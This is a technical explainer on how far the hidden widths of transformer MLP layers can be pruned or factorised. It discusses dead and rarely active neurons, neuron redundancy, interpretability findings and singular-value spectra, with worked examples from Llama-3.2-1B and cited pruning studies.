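# Over-parameterisation of transformer MLP layers: how far their hidden widths can be pruned or compressed

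## What an MLP layer computes and what it means to call it over-parameterised

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In most dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the MLP layers hold most of the parameters. Many researchers have found that they can delete or compress a good part of a trained MLP layer with a modest loss of quality, and have concluded that these layers are over-parameterised. But the term covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

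### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and language models have kept most of the design. A learned table turns each token into a vector, a list of d_model numbers, where d_model is the model width. Each attention or MLP layer computes something from the token's vector and adds the result back. The vector is therefore a running total of the layers' contributions so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

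Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP works on each token's vector alone and applies the same function at every position, and researchers often treat it as the place where a model stores its facts. In the notation of Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, a block with input z does this:

u = z + Attention(norm(z))

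output = u + MLP(norm(u))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size. (Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the addition instead.) The plain MLP layer, also called the feed-forward network or FFN, is

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

The matrix W₁ expands x from d_model numbers to a longer hidden vector of length d_ff, the hidden width. The function σ then acts on each hidden number separately, and W₂ shrinks the result back to d_model numbers. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added constants called biases, which many later models leave out. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into a single d_model × d_model matrix, W₂W₁, so a hidden width above d_model would not let the layer compute anything more.

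The same formula is easier to think about as a sum over hidden neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(aᵢ · x) bᵢ

where aᵢ is row i of W₁ and bᵢ is column i of W₂. Neuron i measures how far x points in the direction aᵢ and adds a matching amount of bᵢ to the residual stream. Deleting the neuron drops one term from the sum. Nothing outside the layer depends on d_ff, whereas every layer in the model shares d_model, so the hidden width is the easiest dimension of a transformer to cut.

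Most recent models use a gated MLP, in which two matrices expand the input in parallel:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and SiLU(t) is t times the sigmoid of t. A gate value of 2 becomes about 1.76, and a gate value of −5 becomes about −0.03, which nearly switches the neuron off whatever W_up produces. This variant is called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and according to *Prox* (2026) it remains the most common gated design. Each hidden neuron has a row of W_gate, a row of W_up and a column of W_down, and removing the neuron requires removing all three. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, calls this constraint paired pruning.

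### The expansion ratio and the weight count

The expansion ratio is d_ff divided by d_model. Vaswani and colleagues chose a d_ff of 2048 and a d_model of 512, a ratio of 4, which became standard for plain layers. Many gated layers use 8/3 instead, which keeps the number of weights the same. A plain layer has two weight matrices, so at a ratio of 4 it has 2 × 4 = 8 times d_model² weights. A gated layer has three matrices, so it reaches the same count at a ratio of 8/3.

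*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared gated and ungated MLP layers with the same number of weights and operations. The baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with a model width of 768 and a hidden width of 3072, and the gated versions had a hidden width of 2048. After 524,288 training steps, log-perplexity on held-out text was 1.677 for the ReLU baseline and 1.636 for SwiGLU, one of the gated versions. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. The gated layer predicted better with a third fewer hidden neurons, so hidden width is a poor measure of capacity when layers differ in design. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Liao and colleagues put the ratio of hidden width to model width in dense models generally between 2 and 4.

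The sizes are easiest to see in a real model. The configuration file of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, lists a model width of 2048, a hidden width of 8192, 16 blocks and no biases. It also lists 32 attention heads (parallel units that each work on vectors of length 64) and 8 key-value heads, so groups of four heads share their keys and values. One block then has these weights:

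| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 2048 × 2048 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention keys | 2048 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Attention values | 2048 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Attention output | 2048 × 2048 | 4,194,304 |
| **Attention total** | | **10,485,760** |
| W_gate | 2048 × 8192 | 16,777,216 |
| W_up | 2048 × 8192 | 16,777,216 |
| W_down | 8192 × 2048 | 16,777,216 |
| **MLP total** | | **50,331,648** |

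The MLP has 83% of the block's weights. The 16 blocks together have about 805 million MLP weights and 168 million attention weights. The table of token vectors, which the model uses again at its output, adds 263 million. The total is about 1.24 billion, in line with the 1.23 billion listed on Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. Each hidden neuron accounts for 3 × 2048 = 6,144 weights.

Llama-3.2-1B's hidden width is 4 times its model width. That ratio is high for a gated layer and gives the model 1.5 times as many MLP weights as the 8/3 rule would. The larger Llama-3.2-3B has the same hidden width of 8192 but a model width of 3072, for a ratio of 2.67. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them further. Pruning experiments on Llama-3.2-1B therefore start from a network that has a relatively wide MLP and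 has already been pruned once.

### Ways of shrinking a layer

Width pruning deletes whole hidden neurons. The matrices become smaller but stay dense, so they run on ordinary hardware and software. For instance, removing 40% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B with Martra's procedure reduces the hidden width from 8192 to 4916 and the MLP weights per block from 50.3 to 30.2 million. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem least useful to zero, and the matrices keep their shape. It can zero a high proportion of the weights, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* that this brings no compression or speed-up without dedicated hardware or libraries.

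Low-rank approximation keeps every hidden neuron and replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. An 8192 × 2048 matrix becomes an 8192 × r matrix times an r × 2048 matrix, which together have r × 10,240 weights instead of 16.8 million. The factorisation saves weights only if r is below about 1,638. At r = 512, 31% of the weights remain.

Some methods use only the weights to choose what to prune. Others run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to see which neurons matter and how to adjust the remaining ones to compensate. One-shot pruning prunes the model once and does not retrain it. The usual alternative is to retrain on text, often with distillation, in which the smaller model learns both to predict the correct next token and to match a larger model's output probabilities. Meta did this with Llama 3.2, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and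 70B as targets.

### What "over-parameterised" can mean

In machine learning theory, "over-parameterised" often means having more parameters than training examples. A linear regression with more coefficients than data points can fit every point exactly, and *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) notes that networks with many more parameters than samples can fit even random labels.

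By that count, large language models are far from over-parameterised. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter for the 1B model. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 8B and 6 trillion for OLMo 3 7B, or roughly 1,900 and 860 per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended only 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed computing budget.

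Counting examples per parameter is a crude test. *Over-parameterization* (2022) objects that redundant samples inflate the count without teaching the model anything, but even if 99% of Llama 3.2's training tokens were redundant, more than 70 useful ones would remain for each parameter. The parameter count can mislead too. A stack of purely linear layers may have many more parameters than a single matrix but computes nothing that the matrix could not, as *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) observes. In experiments reported in *Just How Flexible*, the usual optimisers often ended at solutions that fit far fewer samples than the network has parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) instead compares the number of skills a model must learn with the number of dimensions it has for them, and places language modelling in the under-parameterised regime.

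Pruning experiments test a different claim, that removing part of a trained layer does little harm. *Over-parameterization* uses a similar definition, calling a model over-parameterised if it can still reach near-zero training loss after losing some of its parameters. Language models never get near zero loss, because text is not fully predictable, so pruning studies measure the rise in perplexity or the drop in test scores. Whether a layer counts as over-parameterised then depends on how much harm one will accept.

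Redundancy also depends on how the model was trained. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, switched off whole attention and feed-forward layers, one at a time, in trained translation models. They found fewer unimportant layers when they increased the training data from 5 to 20 million English–French examples, and more when they raised dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Dropout probably makes a network store the same information in more than one place. Wang and Tu also found that they could remove three or four unimportant layers together without loss, but that removing more did serious damage. If two parts can substitute for each other, either one looks dispensable until the other is removed. The same applies to hidden neurons, which is a reason to distrust estimates of redundancy based on removing neurons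 one at a time.

Successful pruning does not establish the strongest claim, that a narrower layer trained from the start would have done as well. A very small network shows why. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2018) uses the XOR problem on the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A ReLU network with one hidden layer must give a positive output when the two coordinates agree and a negative output when they differ. Half the hidden neurons add to the output and half subtract from it. Four neurons are enough if the adding pair has incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the subtracting pair has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The point (1, 1) then activates only the first neuron and yields 2, and the point (1, −1) activates only the third and yields −2.

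Training has to find these weights from a random start, and a ReLU neuron learns only from points on which its input is positive. Since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposites, each adding neuron starts out positive on exactly one of them. Half the time, both adding neurons start out positive on the same point, and neither responds to the other. The subtracting pair has the same chance of missing one of its two points. A random start therefore covers all four points with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and Brutzkus and Globerson proved that in the remaining cases gradient descent ends with at least one point wrong. The four-neuron network thus fails at least 75% of the time, although weights that solve the problem exist.

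Adding neurons makes it more likely that the initial weights cover all four points. With k neurons in each half, the probability is (1 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹)², which is about 88% for k = 5 and practically 100% for k = 50. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that for k above 16, training succeeds with high probability, and that the neurons end up clustered around the few directions that matter. Merging each cluster into one neuron gives a four-neuron network that does nearly the same computation. Because the extra width was needed to find the solution during training, the wide network can be pruned heavily afterwards, but a narrow network usually fails if trained from scratch.

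They found the same pattern in a harder version of the problem, where an input holds many coordinate pairs and the network must detect whether any pair agrees. The four-neuron network can fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. This happens with a probability of at least about 0.69 when every training example contains all the patterns its class allows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a small image network with 120 channels (the image-network counterpart of hidden neurons), grouped the channels into 4 clusters and started a 4-channel network from the cluster centres. After they retrained its other weights, it nearly matched the 120-channel network and beat a 4-channel network trained normally.

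*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports a related result for unstructured pruning, also on MNIST. Its pruned sub-networks, retrained from their original starting weights, kept the full network's accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights remained. With new random starting weights, the same sub-networks dropped below that accuracy when 21.1% of the weights remained.

Pruned networks and networks of the same shape trained from scratch can also reach similar accuracy, at least in image recognition. Liu and colleagues took the shapes that several width-pruning methods had produced and trained them from random weights, with about the same computing budget as the large model had used. For one pruned version of ResNet-34, an image classifier with 73.31% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, fine-tuning the inherited weights gave 72.56% and training from scratch gave 73.03%. For unstructured pruning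 on ImageNet, training from scratch gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes the main finding and attributes it to the learning rates that Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. With better schedules, the pruned networks outperformed the same architectures trained from scratch. The objection is serious, since a badly tuned retraining step makes inherited weights look worthless, and it leaves the question open for image networks. These experiments don't directly test the MLP layers of language models, which would require training models at several hidden widths and comparing them.

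A further claim is that a layer needs only some of its neurons for any single input. A ReLU layer sets some neurons to zero for each token, and which ones varies from token to token. Such a layer might use every neuron somewhere in a large body of text but only a small share of them for any one token. Deleting neurons from it would reduce quality, but software that could predict which neurons will be zero could skip them without that loss.

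## Dead, rarely active and duplicate neurons

Activation sparsity alone does not determine how many neurons can be pruned. Suppose a layer has four hidden neurons, and each fires on a different quarter of all tokens. Three of the four outputs are zero for any token, so the activation sparsity is 75%, but deleting any neuron would leave the layer with no output on a quarter of the text. If instead one neuron fires on every token and the other three never fire, the sparsity is also 75%, but deleting those three would not change the layer's output. If all four fire on every token with identical values, the sparsity is zero, but three can still be deleted if their outgoing weights are added to those of the fourth.

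Average sparsity is therefore a poor guide to how far a layer can be narrowed. The same average can arise whether all neurons fire on some inputs or some neurons never fire, and it does not identify duplicates. Finding neurons that can be deleted requires counting how often each one fires and comparing their outputs.

### Neurons that never activate

In a ReLU layer, a neuron whose input is negative on every token always outputs zero, so deleting it changes no prediction. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such "dead" neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons never fired.

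The dead neurons were all in the first half of each network, and the live neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead ones. Larger models had more dead neurons. The 350M model had none, and it is also the only model in the family that normalises after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. This is only one model, but it suggests that a detail outside the MLP can affect how many MLP neurons die.

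Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These are limited in number, so a wide layer can have a neuron for each and some left over. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons. The live neurons in the early layers fit this account. Many are token detectors, which fire only when the current token belongs to a small group, usually variants of one word. One neuron in the 66B model fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter or a space before it.

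The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 different tokens, but those in all layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer's detectors mostly respond to tokens that earlier layers' detectors do not cover. These neurons almost never activate, but they do not duplicate one another. A pruning method that ranks neurons by average activation would probably remove them early.

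Telling a dead neuron from one that fires only on rare inputs depends partly on sample size. If a neuron fires on a share p of tokens, the chance that it stays silent through N independent tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. For 20 million tokens, that chance is 5% when p is 1.5 in 10 million, so silence on the whole sample is good evidence only against firing rates above that. A neuron with that rate would have fired about 27,000 times on OPT's training text of 180 billion tokens. Real tokens are not independent, because they cluster by topic, so the real threshold is higher. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample.

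Some neurons' activity also depends on a token's position. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fired only on the first few positions of an input, which would look dead in any count that skipped those positions. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons each fire in their own set of position ranges, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. None of the ten is redundant, so they are a real example of the same pattern as the four neurons that fire on different quarters of the text.

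A neuron's weights can also reveal a function that a text sample misses. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its method uses the weights and a calibration text, and can find neurons that never activated on that text. Pruning methods that use calibration data can also miss what a neuron does, and the smaller the sample, the more working neurons will look dead.

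### Neurons that activate on few tokens

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2022) measured activation sparsity in T5-Base, an encoder-decoder language model trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons with ReLU. With random weights at the start of training, about half the activations were positive. By the end, an average of 2.7% were nonzero, or about 83 neurons per token. Individual layers averaged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

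Li and colleagues then checked whether a few neurons were always on and the rest always off. They counted how often each neuron in the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base fired over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons fired on about half the tokens and 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of them, but none were dead. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times. It would probably have looked dead in a sample a tenth as large. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

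Model size is a more likely reason for the contrast with OPT-66B than the amount of text, since the smaller OPT models also had fewer dead neurons than the larger ones. The amount of text does not explain the contrast because Li and colleagues used about a fiftieth as many tokens, which should have made more neurons look dead. The neurons in T5-Base thus come close to dividing the text among themselves, whereas many neurons in the early layers of OPT-66B could be removed.

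They also trained T5 models that differed only in hidden width. On each token, the wider layers had a lower percentage of nonzero activations but a higher number of them, so greater sparsity in a wider layer does not show that the added neurons are useless.

Sparsity does not show that the task was too easy for the layer. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with entirely random labels, which a network can only memorise, and in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. They tentatively attribute sparsity to the training process and show, for a simplified network, that the first gradient steps lower activations.

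### Measuring sparsity when nothing is exactly zero

SiLU seldom outputs exactly zero, so counting zeros does not work for the gated layers of current models. Researchers instead set the weakest activations to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, the perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and most of its influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

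The 7.8% excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and was left untouched in the experiment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The same post extends the measurement to 23 open models, always finding the share of neurons that must stay on for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs per token is much higher. The count rises with size in all four families of dense models that inneratom-ai tested:

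| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This agrees with the older result for T5, although the method and the activation function differ. By either measure, larger models use more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total.

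Each token may require a different set of 286,000 neurons, so these figures do not mean that one could delete 78% of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B. To test width pruning, the experiment would have to keep the same neurons for all tokens.

### Neurons that others can reproduce

A neuron can fire often and strongly and still be unnecessary if other neurons carry the same information. Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, distinguish two ways a neuron can be redundant. A neuron with activation h has low sensitivity if the average of |h · ∂L/∂h| is close to zero, where L is the model's loss on a task. Small changes in the neuron's output then hardly affect the loss. The neuron lacks uniqueness if h equals a fixed weighted sum of the other neurons' activations on every input.

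A neuron may be highly sensitive and still redundant. If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, either can be removed if the other's output is doubled. The XOR networks that Brutzkus and Globerson trained contained many near-duplicates of this kind, which is why merging them did little harm.

Checking every weighted sum takes a lot of computation, so Santacroce and colleagues estimated each neuron's uniqueness from the cosine similarity between pairs of neurons' activations over a batch of tokens. This method finds duplicates but can miss a neuron that is a weighted sum of several others. For example, if three neurons' activations on two tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third is the sum of the other two, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71. Pairwise similarity therefore tends to underestimate how much of a layer the remaining neurons could reproduce.

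Their pruning experiments used GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2 Small, which both have ungated MLPs. They gradually deleted hidden neurons while fine-tuning the models on a task, and compared several ways of choosing which to delete. Random pruning gives every neuron a random score and never updates it. Magnitude pruning deletes the neurons with the smallest weights. Movement pruning adds up −w · ∂L/∂w over the training steps for each weight w and keeps the neurons with high totals. Each term is positive when training pushes the weight away from zero. In the "hard" variant, every layer loses the same proportion of neurons.

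On WikiSQL, where the model has to turn a question about a table into a database query, the full GPT-Neo-125M reached 65.92% accuracy after fine-tuning. The pruned versions came surprisingly close:

| Method | 50% of neurons left | 10% left | 10% left, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.29 | 62.27 | 64.63 |
| Magnitude | 62.71 | 61.10 | 63.90 |
| Hard movement | 65.33 | 64.23 | 65.17 |
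| Globally Unique Movement | 63.88 | 63.81 | 65.65 |

Randomly deleting 90% of the hidden neurons lowered performance by less than four percentage points, or by about one with distillation. Magnitude pruning did worse than random deletion. Santacroce and colleagues measured the surviving neurons and found that those left by magnitude pruning had the lowest sensitivity and uniqueness scores. Their own method, Globally Unique Movement, adds a penalty for neurons that resemble others, and it performed best of the four methods when combined with distillation.

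These results do not show that nine in ten neurons were redundant in the original model. Fine-tuning on one narrow task lets the surviving neurons relearn what that task needs, and WikiSQL accuracy does not measure what else the model has lost. Close copies were also uncommon on more varied text, with about 95% of neurons counting as unique by cosine similarity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

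### Neurons with jobs of their own

Interpretability researchers have long debated whether individual neurons have meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* and hold that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. If they are right, deleting any neuron should do a little damage in many places at once.

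Several studies from late 2026 instead argue that neurons are fairly tidy units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

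Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, pruning a wide layer would mostly remove fine distinctions and leave specialised neurons. A narrow layer trained from scratch would instead learn more general neurons, so the two layers could fail on different inputs even if they had the same hidden width.

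*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, but having a clear role does not make a neuron indispensable.

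They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact. A pruning test that removes one neuron at a time can therefore make a neuron with an interpretable role look dispensable, because other neurons supply related evidence. Removing many of them together can have a larger effect, as with the translation-model layers that Wang and Tu tested.

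A single task may involve very few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task. This helps to explain why a heavily pruned model can still do well on one benchmark, because the benchmark may not depend on most of what pruning removed.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that spreading concepts across MLP neurons would create too much noise. Linsefors limits this claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, and cites a decomposition of a language model's weights that found fewer live MLP components than neurons. If that count is right, some neurons must be inactive or share a component with others, and merging them might lose little. The count alone would not be enough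 to identify which neurons to delete.

The most direct warning for pruning comes from experiments that damaged chosen neurons. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025) studied the MLP layers of Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It uses "neuron" for one row of any of the layer's weight matrices, so its neurons include the outputs of W_down as well as the units that width pruning deletes. Most rows' outputs follow a bell curve across tokens, but a small group in every layer has a very irregular distribution. The paper measures this irregularity by rescaling a row's outputs to mean zero and variance one and taking their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is roughly how far the outputs must move on average to match that curve. The distance was 0.050 for a typical row in Llama-2-7B and 0.524 for an irregular one.

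The irregular rows, which Sawmya and colleagues call entangled, must give very different outputs for similar inputs. In Llama-3-8B, they took the 3% of rows with the highest Wasserstein distance in each MLP matrix and set most of the weights in those rows to zero. Perplexity rose far more than when they did the same to a random 3%, and also more than when they chose the rows with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. General and mathematical reasoning suffered most. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the weights in the high-distance rows, but not when they did the same to random rows.

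Few of the entangled rows are among those with the largest weights, so a magnitude criterion does little to protect them. SparseGPT, the unstructured pruning method in these experiments, removed more weights from them than from other rows, but leaving them intact and pruning the rest more heavily did not help. The experiments zeroed individual weights rather than deleting whole hidden neurons, so they are only indirect evidence about width pruning. Still, they show that the damage from pruning can depend heavily on a small share of a layer, and that average statistics about the layer's neurons are a poor way to identify that share.

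## Low-rank structure in MLP weights and activations

Comparing neurons in pairs can miss a neuron whose activation is a weighted sum of several others'. Low-rank approximation exploits this kind of redundancy on a larger scale, where thousands of neurons might share a few hundred directions.

### Singular values and effective rank

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

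W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for u₁, u₂, …. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. When W multiplies an input x, piece i multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero.

Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that keeping only the first r pieces gives the best rank-r approximation of W, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Its best rank-one approximation has 1.5 in all four places, so every entry is off by 0.5 and the squared errors add up to 1, the square of the discarded singular value. The squares of the original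 entries add up to 10, which is called the matrix's energy, so the approximation keeps 90% of it.

Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers count the directions that matter, and they do so in more than one way. *CoLA* (2025) uses an energy threshold: the effective rank is the smallest k for which the first k squared singular values make up a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. The stable rank needs no threshold. It is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction:

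stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Stable rank can be much lower than the number of directions needed to capture most of a matrix's energy, because one very strong direction is enough to make the stable rank low. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a total energy of 199, so its stable rank is about 2, but reaching 95% of the energy takes 91 of the 100 directions.

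A layer's activations can have a lower rank than its weights. Let W be the weight matrix and let the columns of X be the layer's inputs on many tokens. The outputs WX can have a low rank because W does, or because the inputs vary in few directions even though W has full rank. Activation rank therefore depends on both the model and the text, and text on a single subject may well lower it. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025), a survey, and *Lillama* (2024), a compression method, both conclude that transformer activations are closer to low rank than transformer weights. This comparison does not establish whether the weights themselves are close to low rank.

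### Low rank before the nonlinearity

One kind of low rank in an MLP layer comes from the shape of its weight matrices. In Llama-3.2-1B, W_gate and W_up each map a vector of 2048 numbers to one of 8192. Every output of W_gate is a weighted sum of the matrix's 2048 columns, so the outputs span at most 2048 of the 8192 dimensions, both at random initialisation and after training. If W_gate x is recorded over a million tokens, at least three quarters of the singular values are therefore zero, but this is not evidence that any neuron is redundant.

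The nonlinearity raises the rank of the hidden activations. The smallest example has a model width of 1 and two ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1. Before the ReLU, the hidden vector is (x, −x), which lies on one line for every x. After the ReLU, it is (x, 0) for positive x and (0, −x) for negative x, so the activations span two dimensions. With outgoing weights of 1, the layer computes the absolute value of x. A single ReLU neuron cannot do that, so deleting a neuron because the activations before the ReLU have rank one would break the layer.

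A gate can raise the rank of the activations because it multiplies two projections of the input. Given an input (x₁, x₂), three gated neurons could compute roughly x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Each projection stays within two dimensions, but the products span three, because no weighted sum of two of these functions equals the third. An input with d coordinates has d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairwise products, or about 2.1 million for d = 2048, so the gate can fill all 8192 hidden dimensions. W_down then maps the hidden vector back to 2048 numbers. The rank of the MLP's activations is therefore at most 2048 at the layer's input, 8192 after the gate and 2048 at the output, so a reported rank means little without the place of measurement.

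*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) finds that nonlinear activations, residual additions and normalisation gradually raise the rank of the representation with depth. It uses this effect, which it calls "flow-of-ranks", to explain why SVD often approximates early layers better than later ones. It also reports reducing the memory use of the forecasting model Chronos by 81.4% with no loss of accuracy. That result should not carry over to language models because, by the same analysis, text has high-rank input vectors, which lead to attention matrices that are hard to compress.

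### The break-even rank

Factorising an m × n matrix at rank r replaces mn numbers with an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, which together have r(m + n). The factorisation saves weights only if

r < mn / (m + n)

For Llama-3.2-1B's MLP matrices, factorisation saves weights only below the limit given earlier, a rank of about 1638. Discarding the weakest fifth of the 2048 directions therefore saves nothing, and a factorisation that keeps all of them stores 25% more weights than the original matrix. Halving the number of stored weights requires reducing the rank to 819, or 40% of the directions.

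If a matrix's longer side is e times its shorter side, factorising it saves weights only when the rank is below e/(1 + e) of the shorter side. That limit is 50% for a square attention matrix, 73% for a gated MLP with a ratio of 8/3, and 80% for a ratio of 4. Wide matrices can therefore save weights at a higher relative rank than square ones. However, they also tend to have flatter spectra, as the next measurements show, and this offsets some of the advantage.

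W_gate and W_up multiply the same input, so their low-rank factorisations can share the thin matrix applied to it first, as in *WUSPruner* (Tang, Alistarh and Shen, 2026). In Llama-3.2-1B, a shared rank-r factorisation of both matrices would store r × (2048 + 2 × 8192) numbers, so it would save parameters only up to rank 1820.

### Singular values of trained MLP matrices

In *LoRAP*, which presents a compression method for LLaMA models, Li, Tang and Zhang (2024) measured the share of a matrix's singular values needed to hold 80% of its energy. They repeated the measurement after scaling each column by the size of the corresponding input on calibration text. The last two columns of the table below add a calculation for matrices with LLaMA-7B's dimensions (4096 × 11,008 in the MLP and 4096 × 4096 for the attention keys).

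| Matrix | Directions for 80% of energy | After scaling by inputs | Same, for a random matrix of this shape | Weights left after factorising at the unscaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 15.4% | 5.2% | 39% | 31% |
| W_gate | 53.4% | 52.1% | 56% | 73% |
| W_up | 54.5% | 53.5% | 56% | 75% |
| W_down | 63.7% | 59.7% | 56% | 87% |

The random figures come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts the singular values of a large random matrix from its shape. Compared with these figures, the attention keys have a strong low-rank structure and the MLP matrices have almost none. The spectra of W_gate and W_up are about as flat as those of random matrices, and the spectrum of W_down is flatter. Factorising W_down at this threshold would save 13% of its weights but lose a fifth of its energy.

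A flat spectrum means that no group of directions can be dropped with little loss. The layer may still have learned something, and it may not need all its neurons, since a layer with many dead neurons and a flat spectrum among the live ones would look much the same. Li, Tang and Zhang therefore factorised only the attention matrices and deleted neurons from the MLP. They found that the 1% of MLP parameters with the lowest importance scores mattered a good deal, and kept them.

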